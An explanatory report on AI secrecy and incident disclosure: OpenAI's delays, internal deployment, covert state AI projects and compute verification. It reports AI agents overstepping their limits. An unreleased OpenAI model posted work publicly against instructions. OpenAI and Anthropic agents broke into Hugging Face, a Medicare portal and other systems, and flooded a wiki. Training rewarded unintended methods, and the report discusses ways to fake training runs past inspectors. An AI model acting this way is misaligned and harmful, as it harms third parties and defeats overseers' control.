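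In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the breach 15 months later and reported that the executives had kept quiet because the intruder took no customer information and seemed to have no link to a foreign government.

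OpenAI also made it risky for former employees to talk. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving the company had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, or they could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to the shares. OpenAI dropped the terms, released most former employees from their promises, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. But the threat could silence people without being carried out, and there is no way to count how many stayed silent because of it.

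### Models that outsiders cannot try

AI companies can use a model inside their own business before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. During this internal deployment, outsiders cannot buy the model and test it. Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deception, warned in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a developer could use its best model to speed up its own research and pull far ahead of anything outsiders had seen. The report recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal deployment and share information about it with governments.

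Apollo's warning was largely a forecast, but by 2026 there were real cases to examine. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, described an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. The public had first heard of the model about two months earlier, when OpenAI announced that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. Mathematicians could check the disproof without access to the model, but not the behavior on other tasks that had alarmed OpenAI.

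During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not predicted. In one case it posted a result to a public code repository, despite instructions to post only on the company's chat system. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other developers had already seen it and used the method in their own work. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. The public learned of the pause only after the model had been back in use for several weeks.

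OpenAI presented this as a success for gradual deployment, with some justification. A small, monitored trial revealed faults that earlier tests had missed, and the company published embarrassing details that outsiders would probably never have discovered. But outsiders still had to trust OpenAI that the new safeguards worked. The company had tested them by replaying a small set of earlier sessions, and its own staff judged how serious the remaining failures were.

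OpenAI also said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. On the day it published this statement, it discovered that its models had broken into another company. The statement may still have been accurate, because it covered staff use of one model and the break-in happened during tests. But the model mainly responsible for the break-in was also used only inside OpenAI.

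### When the 2026 incidents came out

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that an AI agent, meaning a model that acts on computers by itself, had attacked its systems. It did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

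One disclosure led to others. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its own test records, where it found three break-ins. OpenAI also searched its records and found that an agent had entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. If Hugging Face had missed the attack or kept it quiet, these cases might have stayed hidden for much longer.

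The table gives the dates for these incidents and two others. A dash means that the date is not public or does not apply.

| Event | Happened | Developer learned | Victim or government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file to the open internet | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | – | 16 September 2026 |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
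| OpenAI agent enters Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | About 20 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | – | Weeks before the public | European Commission, date undisclosed | 4 September |

Anthropic was late to report the incidents almost entirely because it had not noticed them. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reported that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and that the earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three cases on 24 July and tried to notify the organisations on 27 July, but reached only two. The organisations had not noticed the hacks either. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside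 firm that helped run the tests and had given the models internet access.

OpenAI had better opportunities to notice the problem before the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

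OpenAI seems not to have known at first that it was responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, on 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face for help cancelling some exposed credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and only then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. A company trying to hide its role is unlikely to have contacted the victim twice. Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's role about ten days after the intrusion, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

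The wiki case looks more like concealment. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a long-dormant German site for software developers, and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks. They may have told a regulator during that time. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not say when.

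### The Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, 97 days passed between the intrusion and the prime minister's announcement, and OpenAI and the Australian government were each responsible for part of that time. OpenAI apparently did not know about the intrusion for the first 54 days. It then took 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and the Australian government took another two weeks to tell the public.

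OpenAI attributed its 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the delay was a mistake and that it was better to warn people with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, might never have discovered the breach on its own, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. The damage was small, since the portal held aggregate statistics and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records. But Services Australia could not assess the damage or repair the fault until it knew about the breach.

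Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released in November to set out what happened next, day by day. OpenAI's email arrived before dawn on 10 September in a mailbox for tips from the public, and staff read it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the fault on 15 September, took the portal offline and informed the country's signals intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September, nine days after the email. That afternoon a representative of the responsible minister had suggested informing the institute on the Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

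The government also wanted to control the publicity. On 16 September OpenAI published six other incidents, without mentioning Medicare. Two days later a member of the minister's staff asked whether OpenAI would publish the Medicare incident too, and the agency's security chief said he would seek agreement that it would publish nothing without mutual consent. Secrecy had protected the portal while it was still vulnerable, but that justification was much weaker after 15 September, although staff were still checking how far the agent had got. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach in New York on 23 September, already the 24th in Australia, and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long".

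The cases in the table are a small part of the total. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, and said it was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express.

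### What OpenAI chose to publish

OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In August they published a 91-page analysis alongside the company's own 37-page report. Few of the companies that hid what their products could do before 2020 did anything comparable while regulators were still asking questions. But OpenAI asked the groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) points out. That period covered how the agents behaved, but not the warnings in May and June or the week after the attack, when OpenAI worked out that it was responsible. Readers had to rely on OpenAI for an account of how its staff had acted.

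OpenAI was candid in parts of its own report. It admitted that its training had sometimes rewarded models for using unintended methods, which an outsider could not have found out. Unlike invited investigators, state officials can compel a company to hand over documents. Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena earlier that week, and other states had asked it to preserve its records.

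In September OpenAI replaced what it called "ad hoc" disclosures with a regular procedure. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* says that any employee can flag a case of misalignment (behaviour that the people in charge did not intend) and ask the company to make it public. Senior safety staff decide what happens to the request. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* gives deadlines of six business days for incidents that are "ready for disclosure" and twelve for those that need a closer look.

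The six incidents that OpenAI published with the new procedure had waited much longer than twelve business days. OpenAI discovered three of them on 25 May and at least two more in July and August, and published all six on 16 September, according to the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Under the new procedure, the company still decides when a case is ready, and it put complicated cases, especially those involving third parties, on a slower track with no such deadline. There is a good reason for the slower track, because publishing a fault before the victim has repaired it invites other intruders, but it also means that the short deadlines would not have applied to the Medicare case.

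### What companies must report

California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to report certain incidents since January 2026, though it may not have covered the incident on the German wiki. Fortune (2026) oversimplified when it wrote in September that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who receives incident reports | Deadline |
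|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force | EU AI Office and national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | In force | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days (24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger) |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | State regulators | 72 hours |

SB 53 applies to "critical safety incidents". Most of the definition of that term requires death, injury or a catastrophe, which none of the incidents of 2026 is known to have caused. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could dispute whether each of those conditions was met.

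The EU's rules are broader. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web accepts OpenAI's point that thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki do not fit cleanly into any of these categories. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses both the European term, "serious incidents", and the Californian one, "critical safety incidents", so the company evidently expects to deal with both sets of rules.

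These laws have two weaknesses that matter for secrecy. The European deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so a company that does not check for incidents has nothing to report. Anthropic would have owed no report during the three months when it had not read its own test records. The reports also go to officials, not the public. That can be reasonable while a fault is unfixed, but voters then depend on officials to disclose it, and in the Medicare case the officials also waited.

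California requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. The state therefore learns about an unreleased model only in summary, and the public learns almost nothing. It is disputed how far the EU's AI Act applies to unreleased models, because most of its duties depend on placing a model on the European market.

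An employee may have to point out what a company's summary omits. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The main protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. It might do less to protect an engineer who finds a problem by chance, and insiders who have exposed other secrets often worked near the wrongdoing without being responsible for it. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to all its personnel, allows anonymous reports and forbids retaliation. It differs markedly from the exit agreements of 2024, though the company administers the policy itself.

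### Data centres and silent officials

It is ordinary commercial confidentiality for a developer to keep its research plans or a model's design private, but confidentiality is harder to accept when it stops elected officials from speaking to voters. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025), an NBC News review of more than 30 proposed data centres in 14 states, found that in most cases local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. Five elected officials said the agreements barred them from sharing information with constituents. A separate study in Virginia found such agreements in 25 of 31 localities with existing or proposed data centres.

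Developers argue that without nondisclosure agreements competitors would learn their plans, and such agreements are common for other kinds of business too. John Estill, the attorney for Mason County, Kentucky, said that signing one was the only way for officials to stay informed. That may be true, but it leaves officials in something like Senator Wyden's position in 2013, when he knew the facts but could not explain them to the people who elected him. Wyden knew that the rules applied to him, whereas Matt Heinz, a county supervisor in Arizona, said he learned that an agreement covered him only when a developer's spokesperson accused him of breaking it.

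Secrecy did not always help the developers. The Arizona project, which a county memo linked to Amazon, needed water and power from Tucson, but the city's leaders heard few details until late in the process. They rejected it after a public outcry. The county then decided that confidentiality agreements must end 90 days before any vote. In Saint Charles, Missouri, the mayor had begged for months for permission to share details of another project. Its backers withdrew it after strong local opposition, and the city banned new data centres for a year.

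In Mason County, buyers who would not name their company offered one family $10 million for a 250-acre farm, provided they first signed an agreement. The family refused, but 18 of the 20 landowners approached agreed to sell if the project went ahead. Officials took five months to say publicly that the project was a data centre, and the state's public records law let them withhold the documents. But its electricity demand appeared in the regional power cooperative's records for July 2025, which show a new customer asking for enough transmission capacity for a 2.2-gigawatt data centre by 2031.

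## Hiding an AI project from other states, 2024 to 2026

The buyers in Mason County could withhold their company's name, but they still had to ask the power cooperative for 2.2 gigawatts. A government hiding a large AI project from its rivals would have the same problem with electricity, and would also have to hide its chips, cooling equipment and specialists. No government is publicly known to have run such a project in secret, so the available evidence comes from data centres that outsiders have measured, chips smuggled into China, and a secret laboratory in Shenzhen.

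### The footprint of 100,000 chips

Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight chips and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. A project with 100,000 H100s therefore needs about 130 megawatts for its servers. Cooling and other building systems typically add about 30 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), an announcement by a nonprofit research institute that tracks the growth of AI. That brings the total to about 170 megawatts, enough for some 170,000 American homes. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so the site would cost about $5.7 billion.

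The leading data centres had about 100,000 H100s each in mid-2024. Epoch expected the most powerful site of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, to have the capacity of 1.4 million H100s. A hidden project with 100,000 would have about 7 per cent of that. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a project of fixed capacity needs less power and becomes easier to hide, as enrichment plants did. But it also falls further behind the largest projects that aren't hidden.

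A government could divide the chips among several sites. With two sites, each would draw about 85 megawatts; with twenty, 8.5; and with a hundred, 1.7, which an ordinary industrial building might use. The total number of chips and the total electricity bill would stay the same. Dispersal would make one large training run harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and links between cities are much slower than cables inside a building. It is better suited to many small experiments or to the use of finished models. Each extra site also needs a grid connection, guards and technicians, which increases the number of people who can find out and, in the exposure model, the risk of a leak.

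Electricity would probably not be the main obstacle for a determined state. Epoch AI estimated that generating equipment for a 7.4-gigawatt American national project, which would need more than forty times as much power as the example here, would cost about $8 billion. It concluded that chips would run short before power did. Only a handful of factories make advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the best of them need. Specialists are also scarce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands, though it also gives a much broader count that includes every software engineer.

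### What satellites show

Epoch's public database of data centres opened in November 2025 with 13 large American sites. Their computing capacity equalled about 2.5 million H100 chips, out of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. The researchers look mainly for cooling equipment, which sits on roofs or beside the buildings so that it can release heat outside. They count the cooling units and fans, measure the fans' diameter, and use a model to work out how much heat the equipment can remove. From that they estimate power use and then computing capacity, and they check the result against building permits and company statements.

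404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how researchers studied Prometheus, a Meta site in Ohio partly housed in weatherproof tents. They used land-use maps, gas turbine permits and aerial pictures of the cooling equipment to estimate the site's power at 691 megawatts.

Epoch acknowledges that the true cooling capacity may be twice its model's estimate or half of it, depending on how fast the fans run. If the estimate is 170 megawatts, the true figure could be anywhere from 85 to 340, enough for 50,000 to 200,000 H100s. Epoch also expects to miss obscure sites, especially those under 100 megawatts, and says these could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Splitting the example project into two equal sites would put both under 100 megawatts.

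An intelligence service could do better than a small nonprofit like Epoch, because it has more pictures and can intercept communications. But the people it was looking for would be trying to mislead it. Epoch learns of many sites from news reports, rumours and existing databases, and a government with a secret site would suppress these and publish no permits.

The other gap is that Epoch often can't tell who is using a data centre, because AI companies rent capacity from firms such as Oracle and Amazon under agreements that are sometimes secret. Even perfect pictures wouldn't close this gap, because a state could run a covert project inside a well-known commercial data centre without changing how the fans look from above.

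### Chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that smugglers moved chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3 per cent of the world's capacity and roughly a third of China's.

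The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up chips that went missing or were diverted in 2024 and 2025, according to indictments and press reports. The total was about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases supplied nearly nine-tenths of it. In the larger, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was passing them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China, although they say that most of the front company's orders went there. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went.

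The researchers reduced these figures to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled them up to include undetected smuggling. Influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, they chose a median detection rate of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote gives 10 to 60). This guess affects the estimate more than the details of any case. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent, 400,000 at 25 per cent and a million at 10 per cent.

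The second method starts from the black market in China. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 sellers, and New York Times reporters found nearly 100. The researchers multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for each seller's annual sales (about 200 to 12,000 chips), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. They also allowed for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when Washington blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules.

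The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap, and the methods share several cases. Averaging the two also narrowed the range, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent. Other estimates add little independent support. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to reach a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch borrowed part of the think tank's model.

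ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases of foreign chips at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents. If Epoch's median is right, China got more foreign computing capacity through smuggling than through legal purchases. A second ChinaTalk analysis, based on what Chinese companies seem to need, put the country's total at about 2.8 million, which would make the smuggled share closer to a quarter than a third.

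Chip smuggling differs from a secret government project in both scale and visibility. Many smuggled chips went to companies in orders of a few hundred, and even 2,000 H100s need only about 3.4 megawatts. If a government collected 660,000 of them at one site, the site would need about 1.1 gigawatts and be much easier to spot. However, reporters could count the sellers of smuggled chips because reselling restricted chips is legal in China and the sellers wanted customers. A state project that bought through its own front companies would have no reason to advertise.

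In December 2025, Reuters reported on something closer to a hidden AI project. It reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype of the Dutch company's most advanced type of lithography machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The team had finished it in early 2025, and it filled nearly a whole factory floor. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and found former colleagues there also using aliases. The machine could produce the necessary ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

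China had announced its ambitions in chipmaking, so the laboratory's secret was how much progress it had made. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. The prototype already existed by then, though he may still be right about a machine fit for mass production. American intelligence may have known about the prototype earlier without saying so.

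### How much a covert project could gather

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, has made the most detailed public estimate of what a state could hide. In its scenario *Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and check each other's computing. A supplement on covert projects estimates how much China could hide if it cheated.

The estimate, with 80 per cent confidence, is that China could gather between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing at the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous proof. The Americans might still strongly suspect it. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These figures assume that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States also carries out its side of the plan competently. In one branch of the scenario,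 the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has around 200 million, half of them used for AI research.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario, explains how the two governments would trace the rest. Companies that had bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would declare them first. Within a year, inspectors would account for every company holding more than about 2,800. They would be unable to trace roughly 1 per cent of sales, because some chips would have been smuggled or discarded. Satellite pictures would find half of that, and the governments would offer money and amnesty to anyone who reported the remainder. A state that wanted to keep 500,000 chips below the 2,800 threshold would have to divide them among nearly 180 front companies, each of which might attract an auditor.

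The forecasters' upper limit is equivalent to 2.8 million, more than four times Epoch's 660,000. The estimate may still look optimistic, since smugglers got about 3 per cent of the world's capacity into China without any state having to organise it, but the world's stock grows so fast that 660,000 would be only about a third of 1 per cent of 200 million. Whether a state could exceed the upper limit depends mostly on how well governments track new chips in the year or two before a deal, and current export controls have not tracked chips well.

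The forecasters also expect the covert project to progress slowly, because it would have so little computing power. In the branch with 500,000 H100-equivalents, it has about one two-hundredth of what everyone else uses for research. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the hidden share, which he puts at 1.5 per cent, would take more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project gives the covert project less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile.

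The forecasters acknowledge a serious difficulty with this forecast. Their plan makes nearly all AI research public so that rivals can check it, but a covert project could copy any better method it read about. They would therefore steer open research towards using more computing and towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as big libraries of training tasks. The ten-year estimate still depends on nobody publishing a method that needs far less computing, because the covert project could start using it at once. The forecasters disagreed about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they still consider the subject very uncertain.

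A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might cheat even if it had no hope of winning, because the agreement would slow the United States down anyway. This is a fair point about China's motives, but China would get that benefit by signing and complying, so it would need to expect some further gain from a covert project to justify the risk of discovery.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises the politics instead. In the scenario, a president quickly compels American laboratories to cooperate and opens their data centres to inspection, but private companies own the buildings, Congress controls the money and courts would hear the companies' objections. *AI 2040* puts the chance of its scenario happening at only 3 to 15 per cent. The covert project estimate is therefore of little use for judging what China could hide now,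 when no inspections are expected.

### Six layers of checking

Under any agreement of this kind, inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres were doing what their owners said, and also find undeclared computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at RAND, proposes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

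| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | A state may not trust a rival's chips, and older ones may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices read the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips are working | Inspectors need trusted computers to check the declared work |
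| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

Inspectors could use the sensors to catch a false declaration. Suppose a data centre's power use corresponds to 100 units of computing, and its owner declares training runs that account for 80. Inspectors rerun small parts of those runs on a computer that both sides trust, to check that the runs happened and needed as much computing as the owner claimed. If the results match, 20 units are still unexplained. The owner could try to fill the gap with fake training runs, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved problem.

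The paper argues that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance without the others. That seems too optimistic for a covert project, because inspectors cannot attach a network tap or a power meter to a data centre they have not found. The search for hidden sites therefore depends mainly on intelligence agencies, people willing to talk and the accounting of chip sales. These sources are less independent than they look, because a government that recruited a small, loyal staff and kept them away from foreigners would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence at once. Soviet officials limited the number of possible informants at Vector in a similar way.

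Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on some kinds of AI research, eight of them aimed at covert projects. The institute wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher proposes paying whistleblowers and giving asylum to those who have to flee, along with their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

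Scher also proposes international search warrants, which a judge acceptable to the host country might approve. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent. It lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse, though no member has ever used this right. Inspectors under that treaty may also interview staff. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee interviews about AI to prevent abuse, but a researcher would be less willing to reveal a secret project in front of the government running it. Other suggestions include sting operations against people who offer to sell chips to a covert project, and better lie detectors. Existing polygraphs are too unreliable to prove anything, though Scher thinks a weak signal could still justify further investigation.

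### Research on one server

All these plans assume that dangerous work needs a lot of computing. Barnett (2025), whom Scher cites, tested part of that assumption by examining improved methods used in two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. He found that researchers had developed about half of the improvements with less than the capacity of eight H100s, or about 10²¹ calculations in total. Eight H100s fit in a single server that draws around 10 kilowatts. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they can do 10²¹ calculations in under four days. Scher knows of no way to find every such machine, and calls this amount of computing effectively undetectable.

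This is the strongest argument against relying on satellites and chip records, but it has limits. Half of the improvements may not account for half of the progress. Barnett's sample also contains only ideas from successful models, and somebody had to test them at full scale to learn that they still worked. Practitioners say that many ideas do well in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. Another study that Scher cites, by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), found that the benefit of several of the most important improvements depends on the scale of training. A covert team with one server could find promising methods without knowing which of them would work in a frontier model.

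Under an agreement that controlled large training runs but not research, a state could also collect untested ideas for years and try them on its declared data centres if the agreement collapsed. Chip accounting would reveal very little of this preparation. Scher therefore wants to restrict research as well as computing, even though restrictions on research are much harder to verify.

Hidden projects may become harder to detect as AI systems take over more of the work, leaving fewer people who could defect. Running thousands of capable AI systems as researchers would require many chips, which would make a project easier to detect, but smaller models can run on ordinary computers. How much a small hidden project could achieve depends largely on how far a shortage of computing power holds back frontier research, and researchers disagree about that.

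### What exists and what is only proposed

Governments have already exposed some smuggling using satellites, spies, export controls and prosecutors, but most of the specialised equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expected the personnel-based layers to offer some assurance with relatively little preparation, but warned that a determined state could probably get round the technical layers until engineers had made substantial progress. In their summary of an interview about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of the hardware at several billion dollars, with 0.1 to 1 per cent added to the price of each new data centre. They also report that about 99 per cent of AI computing sits in large data centres that their owners could declare.

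IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes, including one fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor computing in other countries without their consent. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START protected that kind of monitoring, with each side promising not to interfere with the other's satellites and other remote observation. The United States and China have made no such promise about data centres.

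After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. Reuters reported that China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments were to hold their next exchange by November. An incident channel could help if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, but each government would still decide what to report, and neither would have to declare its chips.

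## Classified AI work and the legislature, 2024 to 2026

Congress can ask directly about a secret American AI project, while a rival government would need satellites, spies and chip records to find it. If nobody answers, Congress can refuse funding. But that threat works only if the government needs Congress to fund what it wants, as it did for the atomic bomb. Private investors now pay for most AI development, so an agency can use a very expensive model for a small fraction of what it cost to build.

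As of December 2026, no public document shows the US government secretly building an advanced model of its own. In most of the classified work that is publicly known, agencies use models that companies built.

### What is public

On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden told the national security agencies to make more use of AI. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) acknowledged that recent advances had come "mostly outside of Government". It directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to consider large-scale AI when planning computing facilities and, where appropriate, to build facilities that could run the most advanced models. A classified annex covered further subjects, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI, but little else about it is public.

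On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump replaced President Joe Biden's memorandum, then less than 20 months old, with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The new memorandum also revoked some of Biden's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Neither president needed a vote in Congress, so a president can end safeguards that exist only in such a memorandum at any time.

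In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to pay Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each for prototype AI tools for uses ranging from logistics to combat. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. One contract covers OpenAI's work on a classified network. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies.

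In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks* lists seven companies, omitting Oracle. The department did not disclose what it would pay each company, and some of the companies had not yet signed formal contracts.

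Published budgets give only a rough idea of how much the government spends on classified AI. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI for fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but $9.4 billion of that was for uncrewed aircraft, so the two figures are not comparable. The intelligence agencies publish their total budgets but not the share spent on AI. Public records also do not show whether any of the work is in a special access program, or how much officials have told the committees entitled to ask about it.

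On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", whose published task is to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumer groups, religious organisations and AI companies. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that it has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's role, and that it will not be a research laboratory.

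Trump had said he would model the Force on the Space Force, which Congress created by law in 2019, but he created the new Force with a social media post that mentioned no budget. The Justice Department then formed its own task force as a point of contact, under a memorandum dated 13 October that it made public on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, if the task force asks prosecutors to notify it before opening an AI investigation, they should do so.

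### Proposals for a national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made it its first recommendation that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The commission proposed long-term contracts with private companies and the highest priority for their supplies. It publicly asked Congress to vote the money, which the Army did not do for the original Manhattan Project in 1942.

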